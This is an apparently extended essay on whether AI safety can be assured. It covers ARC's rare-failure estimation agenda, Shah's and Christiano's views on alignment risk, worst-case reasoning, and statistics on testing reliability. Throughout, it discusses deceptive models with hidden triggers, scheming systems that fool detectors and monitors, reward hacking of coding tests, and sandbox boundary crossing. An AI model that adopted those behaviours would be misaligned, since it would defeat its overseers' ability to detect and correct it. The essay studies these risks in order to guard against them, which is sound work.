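The warning works only for behaviour that someone has observed. Here, all 256 outputs were known, and their uniformity needed explaining. If a network contains a backdoor that has never been triggered, its normal behaviour may look well explained. ARC therefore expects to build the explanation while the network trains, so that it can take account of how training shaped the network.

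### From an explanation to a safety argument

ARC's *Competing with sampling* applies such explanations to a form of adversarial training. Developers first build a catastrophe detector, for example a team of AI systems that investigates each output at length and marks it 1 if catastrophic and 0 if not. The detector may be far too slow to check everything a model does after release. An adversary then looks for a distribution of inputs on which the detector would often mark the model's outputs 1, while developers train the model to produce fewer such outputs.

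The adversary now only has to find a kind of input for which failure is more likely, rather than a specific input that makes the model fail, provided somebody can estimate the probability of failure. Random sampling cannot estimate it if catastrophes are rare, and rare failures matter because they may become common. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's work, Jacob Hilton (2025) gave the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032, when failure goes from having a tiny probability to happening all the time.

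Suppose that the detector fires only if three conditions all hold, that each holds on one input in a million, and that the structure of the model and the inputs shows the conditions to be independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Finding this by brute force would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Estimating the probabilities of the three conditions separately would take about a million samples each. Those estimates would be rough, since a million samples would contain, on average, only one case of each condition. Estimating each probability to within about 10 percent would take about 100 million samples per condition, which is still a tiny fraction of 10¹⁸.

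The estimate is this low only because it assumes the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025 and then wrote a series about the obstacles in its agenda, makes this objection in his post *Low Probability Estimation*. He imagines a model that turns catastrophic when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. Multiplying the three frequencies gives a probability of 8 in a trillion, but people who write unkind prompts may well write untrue ones too. If the three properties always occurred together, the probability would be 2 in 10,000.

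No analysis of the model's weights would reveal that correlation if it exists only among the people who write prompts. ARC accepts this. It wants its estimates to reflect every correlation the model has learned, because a scheming model can exploit only those. Matolcsi found this position reasonable, but thought it meant giving up on predicting how often a model will misbehave by accident. This matters less for worst-case safety in Christiano's sense, since he only wanted to exclude malign failures.

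The plan's second weak point is the detector. A model smarter than the detector could learn to fool it, and training would then reward the model for doing so. ARC's intended remedy is mechanistic anomaly detection. If an explanation shows why the detector normally stays silent, an algorithm could flag cases in which it stays silent for an unusual reason, and training could penalize those too. In a 2026 account of its research, however, ARC says that nobody has turned this idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the work is mostly on hold. Even a perfect estimate of how often the detector fires would therefore not measure how often the model causes a catastrophe.

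### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture is about how well a network's average output can be estimated from the network's structure. The network M, with parameters θ, takes a context c and a random input x and outputs a number, such as 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The average is over x, for a given c.

According to the matching sampling principle, every architecture has an estimator that works for all parameters θ, as long as someone supplies it with a suitable explanation of θ. The explanation can be no longer than a constant multiple of the length of θ. For every tolerance ε, the estimator has to meet three requirements:

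- Its running time is at most a constant multiple of 1/ε² runs of the network, about as long as it takes to try 1/ε² random inputs.
- Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is no larger than sampling would give with that many inputs: E_c[(estimate − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))], where E stands for an average and Var for the variance.
- It is mechanistic.

ARC added the context because, in the first version, the explanation could state the answer and the estimator could copy it. With many possible contexts, a short explanation cannot list all the answers, so it has to contain something generally useful about the network.

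ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Loosely, a mechanistic estimator must deduce its answer from the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose that a simple argument predicts an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of a hundred tested inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic estimator with no further explanation must answer 100/2ⁿ, where n is the number of input bits, because it can revise the prediction only for those hundred inputs. If the network does always output 1, ARC believes that a short explanation for this exists, and the estimator may answer 1 once it has that explanation.

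The word "mechanistic" is undefined, but the conjecture would be trivial without it, because ordinary sampling meets the first two requirements. ARC's researchers say that in practice their opinions about what counts as mechanistic are strong enough to guide their work. That may be enough for research, but it is a poor basis for a safety argument that outsiders have to check.

Deduction might keep up with sampling because an estimator that is given a system's structure can use it to decide what to check. ARC imagines a circuit with 100 input bits that should output 1 half the time according to a simple argument, but actually does so 49 percent of the time. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. If the difference arises because different gates share inputs, an explanation can include that fact. If it arises because only the first ten bits matter and, by pure chance, 49 percent of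 their 1,024 combinations give a 1, the explanation can identify those bits and the estimator can check all the combinations.

#### What holds on average and what holds always

The principle has several versions, which promise different things:

- In the average-case version, the parameters are random and the estimator gets no explanation. It may do badly on some networks as long as it does well on average.
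- The main version covers all parameters, including ones that an enemy has picked. But the error is still an average over contexts, and the principle only promises that an explanation exists, without any way to find it.
- In the "train and explain" version, a second algorithm builds the explanation alongside training and takes at most a constant multiple of the training time. The error is an average over contexts and over the random choices made in training.

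ARC cannot demand accuracy in every context, because a context might encode an arbitrary computer program that the explanation doesn't cover. The "train and explain" version is the one developers could use. If building the explanation took as long as training, it would double the cost, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding catastrophe. But this version allows the estimate to be badly wrong after an unlucky training run, and developers want to know about the one model they have trained.

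Matching sampling would also not be enough for rare catastrophes. Suppose a catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ and there is enough computing time for a million samples. The principle then allows a typical error of about 10⁻¹², a million times the true probability, so an estimator could output zero every time and stay within the limit. ARC says it aims for more than the principle requires. It expects a mechanistic estimator that matches sampling on every network to do far better on highly structured networks, such as trained ones. The three-condition example shows how that could happen, but the plan for avoiding catastrophes depends on this expectation, which is separate from the conjecture.

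### A result for wide random networks

In May 2026 ARC published its strongest evidence so far. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. The weights are random, as they are before training. The task is to estimate a given network's average output over inputs that follow a normal distribution.

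A single neuron's average output can be calculated without sampling any inputs. Suppose a neuron computes 3x₁ + 4x₂ and then replaces negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the sum is normal with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. A standard formula then gives the average after ReLU as 5/√(2π), or about 1.99.

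The next layer is harder because the neurons' outputs no longer follow a bell curve and are correlated through their shared inputs. The algorithm therefore tracks summary numbers called cumulants. First-order cumulants are the averages, second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The algorithm calculates how each layer changes the cumulants, approximating ReLU with polynomials, until it reaches the output. Keeping more orders takes longer but gives a more accurate answer.

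Wu and colleagues proved that for networks of fixed depth with n neurons in each layer, their best algorithm reaches a squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε². Sampling takes time of order n²/ε², so for wide enough networks the new method is faster by a factor of n. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, and the speed-up requires ε² to shrink at least as fast as 1/n².

The experiments used ReLU and networks up to 256 neurons wide:

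- With four hidden layers, the best versions beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computing budget, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.
- With two hidden layers, the advantage was around 1,000.
- With eight hidden layers, the method fell behind sampling once it tracked cumulants up to the fourth order.

These figures count arithmetic operations. But the method often took longer to run than sampling, because ARC did not seriously try to optimize the code.

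The test on rare events bears most directly on catastrophes. The researchers changed the final step so that the network output 1 if a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. With the computing budget of about 5,700 samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than about 1 in 5,700. The new method had a typical relative error below 30 percent for events a hundred times rarer than that, and it remained more accurate than the other methods until events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

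This is good evidence that there are ways other than testing to learn how often a network does something. The researchers predicted events that they would almost certainly not have seen in a sample that took the same amount of compute. However, Matolcsi pointed out that in earlier experiments on small language models, the method inspired by ARC's ideas did worse than importance sampling, a technique that searches for inputs likely to produce the rare output.

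Random networks are also the most favorable case for the presumption of independence, because nobody has selected their weights for anything and any hidden structure is accidental. Training selects heavily among possible weights, so it can produce hidden structure that violates the presumption.

### What is missing for trained networks

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its result to part of the base case in a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, and ARC can now make good estimates for some random networks. The inductive step would be to update the estimator after each small change that training makes to the weights. ARC expects this step to be much harder.

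The current algorithm starts from a bell curve and tracks the simplest departures from it. In a trained network, a few very specific, complicated departures may matter more than all the simple ones, and the estimator would need extra information about which ones to track. One idea is to describe a more structured distribution from which the trained weights could plausibly have been drawn at random, so that the methods for random networks would apply again. ARC does not think this works quite as stated.

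ARC also wants to follow training because the finished weights may not be enough. In theory, someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals only its input-output behavior. If the advice grows along with the network, any fact the model learns and could use in a harmful plan should also enter the estimate.

Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, using their estimate of the error instead of sampled errors. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suspect that the estimates became less reliable as the smaller network stopped being random.

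The prospects are worse for networks that have learned even a simple task. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of small trained models, offered as test cases for explaining networks completely. The models have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, while large language models have hundreds of billions or more. Christiano wrote in 2026 that ARC could not yet succeed "even for the simplest networks" and that explaining these models would be a huge milestone. ARC also says that it has no non-trivial example of finding structure and using it in an estimate that it fully understands, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

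The theorems also assume that inputs follow a known mathematical distribution, but no formula describes what people type into a chatbot. ARC is willing to learn about the inputs from samples because training has not shaped the outside world, whereas it may have shaped the model to fool its developers. One can therefore count how many people ask for help with homework, but should not rely only on counting how often the model behaves well. Even samples of the inputs could mislead if someone poisoned the data.

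### Can everything be explained?

Matolcsi's most basic doubt was about which facts an explanation may leave unexplained. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the training data did. The reasons for that pattern lie in American political history, and no analysis of the network will uncover them, so the explanation has to accept the pattern as a brute fact. But if this is allowed, it is unclear why an explanation couldn't also accept as a brute fact that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to. Such an explanation would be useless, because a scheming model also fits that description.

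At the time, ARC hoped that a suitable measure of quality would steer the search for explanations towards whatever mattered. Matolcsi did not see how it could, because the search would have to spend its limited effort on uncovering any scheming, which might contribute nothing to the model's performance, while ignoring countless other facts equally irrelevant to performance. Hilton came to agree that no realistic application to alignment could avoid the problem of brute facts.

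Christiano gave a different answer in 2026. An explanation may now assume only facts about the data, and it must explain everything that happens by computation. For example, ARC's methods should be able to deduce how much losing its queen lowers a chess program's chances, more accurately than one could by playing a comparable number of games. ARC would prefer the assumed facts to be simple, such as "Obama follows Barack". "This model always behaves well" does not qualify because it is about as complicated as the model itself.

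This reply draws a much clearer line than ARC had before. Christiano acknowledges that it also makes the task larger, because ARC now has to account for all the structure a model has learned, not just the parts that look dangerous. Matolcsi replied that he was no longer close enough to the work to engage with the update.

Some of the objections in *Low Probability Estimation* stand even if explanations exist. Matolcsi asks for the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random words from a dictionary, writes at least a hundred words that end in "I want to kill you". He does not see how anyone could add up the probabilities of the many unlikely routes to that ending. ARC usually responded that its estimates only need to be as good as what the model itself "knows", but after a year of trying, Matolcsi still could not say what that meant.

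The RSA-2048 trigger, which a deceptive model could use to recognize that training is over, is an even harder case. An adversary that cannot factor the number can include the correct factors in its distribution only by luck, with a probability below 10⁻³⁰⁰. Even a perfect estimate of the risk would then be negligible, and training against such a small number would have no effect. ARC knows about the problem and wants the adversary to be able to use distributions that nobody can sample from, such as one consisting of the correct factors. Matolcsi knew of no proposal for doing this.

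Dmitry Vaintrob, who came to neural networks from mathematics, likes the work on independence but doubts that it can be the foundation for everything else. He compared ARC to Stephen Wolfram, who believes that cellular automata (simple grid-based programs) will lead to a theory of all physics. Cellular automata can be interesting, and even useful to physicists, without leading to such a theory. Vaintrob expects that networks work the way they do because of particular features of the world and of learning, which researchers will have to discover by studying actual models. For instance, he asked which independence assumption would suit the texture of a cat's fur in an image network, and found that ARC did not have even a guess. He also noted that researchers can use surprise accounting to grade an explanation, but it does not help them find one.

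Hilton called this probably the best critique of the agenda he had read. He was comfortable defending the broadest version of ARC's approach, but thought ARC had focused too much on its most specific version in the past. The later matching sampling principle addresses part of the objection by giving ARC a test it can fail, since anyone can check whether an estimator beats sampling. But ARC has passed the test mainly on random problems, and Vaintrob's point was about what networks learn.

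### Christiano's odds

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) describes the agenda as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He thinks this is very likely because mathematicians and physicists have eventually made sense of almost every surprising result they found, a pattern the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the "no coincidence principle". Christiano sees no reason why a network with trillions of parameters should be different in kind.

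The second bet is that finding an explanation for a phenomenon is not much harder than finding the phenomenon itself. People both discover and explain mathematical patterns by hand. Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights used in training, finds far more complicated behaviour, and Christiano hopes it can find the explanations too. He puts the chance of this at less than 50-50.

Even if both bets succeed, people would not be able to understand the explanations. In the discussion of the post, Christiano said that when a chess program does not try to win, the system would lower its estimate of the program's chances without ever reporting that the program is not trying. Similarly, developers could ask the system how likely it is that an incident would look horribly wrong if they investigated it, and this probability should rise sharply when a model attempts a takeover. But a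 model might still take over in a way that no investigation would reveal. Christiano thought such estimates would provide most of what people want, but he called the approach "still far from bulletproof".

He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, to do so for models trained on real-world data, and to answer questions about behaviour that sampling cannot. Christiano thought in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that fully automating AI research could take anywhere from several months to several years, so ARC may not have much time.

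Matolcsi gave the ambitious plan roughly zero chance of success, though he thought it might produce useful techniques along the way. Christiano also expects it to fail, but he thinks it is worth working on because success would greatly reduce the risk of a takeover and the alternatives are not safe bets either. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarizes an interview in which Christiano gave no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will cut the total risk by a couple of percent, for example from 20 percent to 19.6 percent. If ARC's bets are going to fail, he sees a significant probability that it will find out within six to twelve months.

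## The view that enough confidence can be had without a worst-case argument

Powerful AI systems may go into use before anyone has a proof of their safety or a working version of ARC's explanations. The researcher who opened the 2019 discussion of proofs thought this was overwhelmingly likely, whatever the alignment field did, but still did not think catastrophe was close to inevitable. This was almost certainly Rohin Shah, who made the same argument in his newsletter about five months later, including the worry that developers might apply a "bandaid" where they needed a real fix. He had also made the argument in an interview with AI Impacts on August 6, 2019.

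### Confidence from other sources

Shah argued that proof and trial and error are not the only ways to gain confidence in a plan, using the example of catching a flight. Travellers have no proof that their plan will work, and they didn't arrive at it by repeatedly missing flights, but they know roughly how taxis, airports and timetables work, and that is enough.

He also thought that a proof requires far more than a check. Someone who reads the messages between Alice and Bob can often tell whether Bob is manipulating Alice, but to prove that Bob will never manipulate anyone, they would need an argument that covers every conversation Bob might have.

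Shah agreed that watching a system's behaviour in a laboratory is insufficient, but he thought researchers could also work out what its goals would lead it to do if it had a great deal of power. They could also pose a scenario and see if the system considers whether it could get away with deceiving people. Nobody in 2019 had the tools to read a model's reasoning that closely, but Shah thought that anyone who insists on proof has to argue that such tools will never exist or would not solve the problem.

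On this view, a technique can be worth having even if nobody can show that it catches everything. So Shah could welcome work on Christiano's three techniques without expecting a guarantee from them.

### Small failures before large ones

Shah was optimistic mostly because he expected that before any AI system failed in a way that killed everyone, less capable systems would fail for the same underlying reason in bad but survivable ways. He expected people to notice these failures, understand them and fix the cause.

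In the interview he applied this to deception. He could hardly imagine AI causing extinction without deceiving people, because people who saw it coming would turn the system off. So he would be very surprised if no earlier system had attempted a deception that people survived. If developers build capable systems by training them, a system that works against people must at some point have learned that doing so is useful, and someone could notice this.

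Shah expected developers to fix the cause because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. As a precedent, he cited the large amount of research that followed once people noticed that AI systems treated some groups unfairly. Companies kept using the systems in the meantime, which Shah thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. The precedent shows that researchers respond to a visible problem, but it gives less reason for confidence when the problem is dangerous to leave in place while they work on it.

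He gave an "extremely rough" 90 percent chance that AI would not cause extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those who already worried about the long-term future. If AI capabilities made a sudden jump, he put the chance of doom at 70 percent, though he was much less certain of that figure. The two estimates are consistent only if he thought the chance of such a jump was at most about one in seven, since 0.7 × 1/7 accounts for the whole 10 percent. Someone who thinks a jump is 50 percent likely should therefore be far more pessimistic, even if they accept everything else he said.

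Shah also conceded that his argument could not support more than 99 percent confidence. He said that if he controlled whether to switch on a powerful AI, he would be extremely interested in the claim that doing so without a proof is irresponsible. But he didn't control this, and he expected that whoever did would go ahead with less confidence than they should have. His argument is therefore better suited to predicting how things will go than to justifying a decision to deploy a particular system.

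### Patches and surprises

Shah himself said the most likely point of disagreement is whether developers will fix causes or symptoms. A reader of his newsletter replied that machine learning has a strong culture of trying random fixes until something seems to work. Another critic, in *Why isn’t the threat clear once the problems are discovered?*, doubted that anything short of a Chernobyl-scale disaster would change that culture. This critic also thought that a system able to cause such a disaster would need only slightly more capability to cause a global catastrophe. If so, the smaller disaster might not come first as a warning, even without a sudden jump in capability.

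Other participants in the 2019 discussion expected some failures to appear only in very capable systems. Suppose developers train a system on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. A weak system may have no better way to score well than to do what they want, but a stronger one finds unintended ways to raise the score. Shah hoped that decision-makers would recognize this pattern from milder cases, such as recommender systems that maximize clicks, and would want a good reason to think it would not recur. That is plausible for a proxy people already distrust, but it helps less with a system that understands its own training and behaves well until it no longer has to.

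An AI system might also have very uneven abilities. One participant imagined a system that cannot hold a conversation but can carry out a sophisticated covert plan to take over the world. People would underestimate it because it fails at easy things. Shah replied that such scenarios require long-term planning, which he expected to be among the last abilities AI systems would gain. The participant thought planning algorithms were already good and that a system could find hidden strategies without knowing enough about the world to look smart to a person.

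Chatbots have since mastered conversation, but no one has yet seen an AI try to carry out such a plan. The example therefore looks wrong, although the general warning about uneven abilities does not depend on it.

### Why trust everyday confidence?

The same participant agreed that people have many ways of becoming confident without proof, but objected that nobody knows which principles justify that confidence. A person can weigh everything they know, end up almost certain, and still be wrong about how the world works. The participant expected informal reasoning to work fairly well for early systems and to become less reliable as AI became vastly superhuman, and attributed much of the disagreement to different prior beliefs about how well such reasoning works.

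Taken literally, the objection would also be a reason to doubt that people can catch a plane. A narrower version is more convincing. Travellers have caught planes many times, quickly find out when a plan was bad, and can buy another ticket. Nobody has a similar record of controlling systems smarter than people.

Surviving a flight is a better comparison than catching one, and the record of past flights is enormous. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), puts the rate of fatal accidents in modern commercial aviation at about one in 16 million flights. Using flight records alone, it would take about 48 million flights without a fatal accident to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than that. Barak adds that the industry took 50 years to reduce deaths per kilometre travelled about a hundredfold. AI developers do not have 50 years, and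 they have no single outcome like a safe landing to count.

This does not make proof the only alternative. Another researcher imagined developers about to launch a powerful AI who are only 50 percent confident that it will bring the period of acute danger to a good end. The researcher wrote that demanding a proof from them would be "crazy", but that they should be able to say why they are even that confident. Shah's argument partly explains such confidence for AI development as a whole, but developers would still need reasons that apply to their particular system.

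### When to assume the worst

Shah thought the best argument for requiring proof came from computer security, where an opponent looks for whatever the defenders missed. He granted that anything short of proof may not be enough once an adversary is optimizing against people, but he thought other methods could justify confidence that an AI will not become such an adversary.

The alignment researcher Buck Shlegeris drew a similar distinction in *Worst case thinking in AI alignment* in 2021, after noticing he had been making a mistake about it himself. He thought people confuse several reasons for assuming the worst, each of which calls for a different reply to the objection that a scenario is far-fetched.

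| Reason to assume the worst | Example | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Something is optimizing against you | A misaligned AI proposes actions, and ten smart people look for hidden traps | Nothing is selecting for bad actions, or they are too hard to find |
| Most of the possibilities are bad | Most of the models that training could produce are misaligned | The bad share is smaller than that |
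| A solution to the hardest case also covers easier ones | Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message | The assumption makes the problem impossible to solve |
| Work makes the most difference in bad cases | Someone who thinks doom unlikely prepares for worlds where it is a closer call | The same work would do more good elsewhere |
| Many unlikely things could each go wrong | A terrorist joins the team that labels training data | All such scenarios together are still negligible |

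Following a suggestion by Mary Phuong, Shlegeris separated reasons to expect things to go badly from reasons to work on the cases where they do. Someone might expect trouble because there is an active opponent or because most of the possibilities are bad. But someone can also work on the bad cases without expecting them, as when a cryptographer plans for an eavesdropper without believing that one is listening.

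When a system may be working against its overseers, the first row of the table applies to the actions it chooses. Suppose a system can choose among a million plans, ten of which are catastrophic but look fine to the overseers. If it chose at random, it would pick one of the ten once in 100,000 times. If it is looking for such a plan and can find one, it will pick one every time. Now suppose better review exposes nine of the ten. The risk from a random choice falls to one in a million, but the hostile system still uses the tenth plan.

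The training process, by contrast, has no intent to cause harm, so the risk depends on how common malign models are among those it might produce. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 equally likely models are malign, and that a check catches 270 of these and passes all 700 safe ones. Developers who discard each model that fails and train a new one until one passes will end up with a malign model 30 times in 730, or about 4 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent without the check.

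Shah was right that an imperfect technique can be valuable, provided it makes a malign model less likely to exist. It is much less valuable against a malign model that already exists and can look for gaps in the technique.

In practice the two situations can overlap. Training selects for whatever looks good to the overseers, so it can produce a system that is good at hiding even though gradient descent is not an adversary. The 4 percent in the example depends on developers discarding the models that fail the check. If they train those models until they pass, some of the 270 may pass while still malign. Christiano describes a related danger in *Returning to ARC*. If a smart system drifted into wanting to be deployed as widely as possible, it would do whatever made it look aligned in tests, and training would reinforce the drift.

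### Being ready in time

Shah later helped to turn his outlook into a research strategy at Google DeepMind. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) explain that some approaches could provide "more robust, general theoretical guarantees" but might not be ready in time, while developers could use imperfect empirical approaches sooner. The team finds it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so it mainly works on measures that developers can quickly add to existing training methods.

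The strategy relies on what the team calls approximate continuity. If computing power and research effort increase gradually, general capabilities should not make large jumps. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time, since AI may speed up AI research. But if each step in capability is modest, developers can test their measures at every step and find which assumptions no longer hold. The measures then have to work only for the next several increases in scale, whereas a full worst-case guarantee would have to hold for an arbitrarily capable system.

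Shah and his co-authors depart from the 2019 argument on severe harms. They write that developers cannot wait to see such harms in the real world before deciding how to prevent them, and must anticipate the danger and look for weaknesses through deliberate tests. This strategy doesn't need a small disaster as a warning, but it depends on how well tests show what a system would do outside them.

Under the plan, developers first try to train a model that does not pursue misaligned goals. In case that fails, they treat the model as an untrusted insider, restricting what it can reach and monitoring what it does. Shah and colleagues warn that using the monitor's verdicts as a training signal might teach a model to hide bad behaviour, which is how the check in the example could stop working. They expect ordinary safety engineering to drastically reduce the risk from honest mistakes.

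They aim to cover systems that match or exceed the top 1 percent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they leave new risks from superintelligence to future work. When a critic asked about a plan for a misaligned superintelligence, Shah said in *rohinmshah's Shortform* that his personal plan might be to forecast capabilities and risks, work out how to address them, and repeat. The critic found this extremely vague and expected any large, important project to have a roadmap. Shah replied that, in his experience, projects requiring up to about ten person-years of research do have roadmaps, but large and complex ones don't.

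He also answered the common objection that humanity gets only one try. He agreed that methods must at some point transfer from AI systems that cannot take over to systems that can, and that developers need to have solved the problems by then. But he thought this gap was much smaller than the one between Gemini 3, a Google model from late 2025, and superintelligence.

That is a good reply to the worry that developers will leap from a chatbot to a superintelligence, but a weaker one to the worry about scheming. A scheming system has a reason to change its behaviour just when it becomes able to win, so a small step in capability could bring a large change in behaviour. Shah acknowledged that the evidence so far should not make anyone feel much better about scheming, because the systems were not yet capable enough for their behaviour to be very informative about it.

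### The chance that existing methods break down

In August 2026, Christiano guessed that there was a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods for alignment and control would break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He thinks most current research tries to influence how models generalize from their training, prevent malicious behaviour from succeeding, or detect misalignment. He worries that many of these methods would fail together. Very capable models might learn to pursue whatever is rewarded in training, however developers arrange the details. People might also eventually be unable to recognize malicious behaviour even when someone points it out.

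Using many methods adds little confidence if they share a weakness. Ten methods that each had a 25 percent chance of failing independently would all fail together about once in a million times, but that rises to 25 percent of the time if their failures all have the same cause.

A commenter found the estimate confusing because current AI systems already do things their developers do not want. Christiano explained that he considers a method to have broken down when nobody can use it to get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over. By that definition, existing methods have not broken down, and he thinks developers could push them much harder than they do.

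The other 70 to 80 percent is therefore not his estimate that things will go well. He thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could work in principle but that AI takes over anyway because developers apply them badly. Existing methods could also break down and researchers could find a replacement in time. The commenter still doubted that there was much existing technique to push further, since most so-called alignment techniques looked to them like ordinary reinforcement learning with hand-adjusted rewards.

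Christiano also doubts that watching methods fail will show people how to repair them. He sees no conceptually surprising difference between a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to get a reward and one that would try to take over the US government. Scaling up similar behaviour to smarter models would lead from the first to the second. This partly supports Shah, who predicted that small failures would come first and have the same cause as large ones. But Shah also expected understanding to lead to a fix, while Christiano thinks people could see the failure early and understand it perfectly well without having a remedy that works on a smarter model.

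### A problem that became rarer

In the comments on rohinmshah's remarks, a critic complained that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, sometimes cheats on coding tasks by finding the tests that will grade its work and writing code that passes them without solving the problem. The critic granted that this seemed to have declined after efforts to reduce it, but was no less worried about future systems. The apparent decline modestly supports Shah's view, since people noticed the behaviour while it was survivable and acted to reduce it.

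It is harder to say how much such a decline proves. Suppose a developer tests a model in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from everything outside, and the model uses outside credentials in 40 percent of scenarios. The developer works on the problem, and a new version uses them in 4 percent.

The developer could not tell from the fall whether it had removed the cause. The new version might have become less willing to cross boundaries in general. Or it might have learned only that using outside credentials brings a penalty, and still be willing to cross boundaries that training never covered. Christiano thinks penalties risk this result, with models that still seek reward but try harder to avoid getting caught. A model as prone to misbehave as the old version would show the same fall if it suspected a test in 90 percent of scenarios and held back in all of them.

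A lower failure rate also doesn't limit the damage from the failures that remain. A commenter raised this objection with Barak, saying that current safety methods in general seemed to make failures rarer without ruling out the worst ones. At 4 percent, the new version in the example would still cross the boundary in one of every 25 scenarios, and any of those crossings could do serious harm.

Testing the model on boundaries that the developer had neither trained on nor used to choose between versions would give better evidence of a real fix. If the rate fell just as far there, it would be much less plausible that the model had merely learned to avoid one penalized act. A model that can recognize tests could still pass, so researchers would also want evidence from its internal reasoning or from real use.

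## Can a search that finds no failures show that there are none?

If the model passes all of those fresh tests, how much this proves depends on how the developer chose them. Tests drawn at random from the situations the model will meet in use support a precise but modest statistical conclusion. An adversary hired to look for failures may test situations that are far more dangerous, but there is no standard formula for what to conclude if the adversary finds no failures.

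### What random tests can establish

If a system fails on a fraction p of inputs, its chance of passing n independent random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A system with a failure rate above 3/n would have at least a 95 percent chance of failing one of the tests. This rule gives the figures of 3,000 starts for the backup cooler and 48 million flights for aviation.

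A target of one failure in a billion therefore takes three billion tests without a failure. At one test a second, that is 95 years. Computers can run tests in parallel, but an overseer also has to judge the results. At a minute per result, this takes 50 million hours, or a year's work for about 25,000 people. If one failure turns up, the requirement rises to about 4.7 billion tests. Even a system that meets this target could cause several catastrophes a year in heavy use.

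The 95 percent describes the testing procedure. It is not the probability that this particular system meets the target, which also depends on what people believed about the system before they tested it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that kind of probability for critical software. They assumed that failures arrive at random at a constant average rate, that test conditions match real ones, and that the observer starts out finding every failure rate equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the result is

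P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

As with the 40-bit filter, a system that has run for some time without failure has only an even chance of running that long again without failure. To establish an even chance of surviving a billion hours would therefore take a billion hours of failure-free testing. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of surviving a million is only 0.1 percent.

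Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged that nobody is that ignorant about a system they have built. So they asked what someone would have to believe before testing to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a system has a 50 percent chance of surviving a million hours. In one of their examples, the person must already have put that chance at 46 percent, so the testing raised it by four percentage points.

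Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA without using prior beliefs, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They assumed that every input has the same chance of causing a failure and that failures are independent. If a flight system may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights, its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. Waiting for one copy to fail would take more than 1.1 million years, and running 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 114 years.

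Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that act rarely but are quick to test. If a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. An AI system that makes only a few important decisions a year might qualify, if someone could simulate those decisions realistically.

That proviso now matters more than computing time. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found their basic message still valid after 20 years. Cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but people then had to worry whether they could trust the simulation and the procedure for judging outputs. For an AI system, the overseer judges the outputs. If it always overlooks one subtle kind of catastrophe, three billion passes are no evidence about that kind.

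### A low failure rate and no faults

Everything so far concerns how often a system fails, and not whether it can fail at all. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, connect the two. A program has a fault if at least one input makes it fail, so

P(no failure in T uses) = P(no faults) + P(faults) × P(no failure in T uses, given faults).

For a faulty program with a fixed failure rate, the second term shrinks towards zero as T grows. The first term stays the same. Their examples show how much this matters for systems in heavy use:

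| System | Uses over its lifetime | Failure rate per use | Chance of no failure, ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection system in a nuclear plant | 60 | 1 in 1,000 | 94% |
| Flight-critical system on 400 airliners | 3.6 million | 1 in 10 million | 70% |
| Critical system in a million cars | 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 5% |

Even if a carmaker could demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion, it would still have to expect a failure once its cars had been driven enough. But if it were 90 percent sure that its software had no dangerous faults, it would have at least a 90 percent chance of never seeing a failure caused by one, however many cars it sold.

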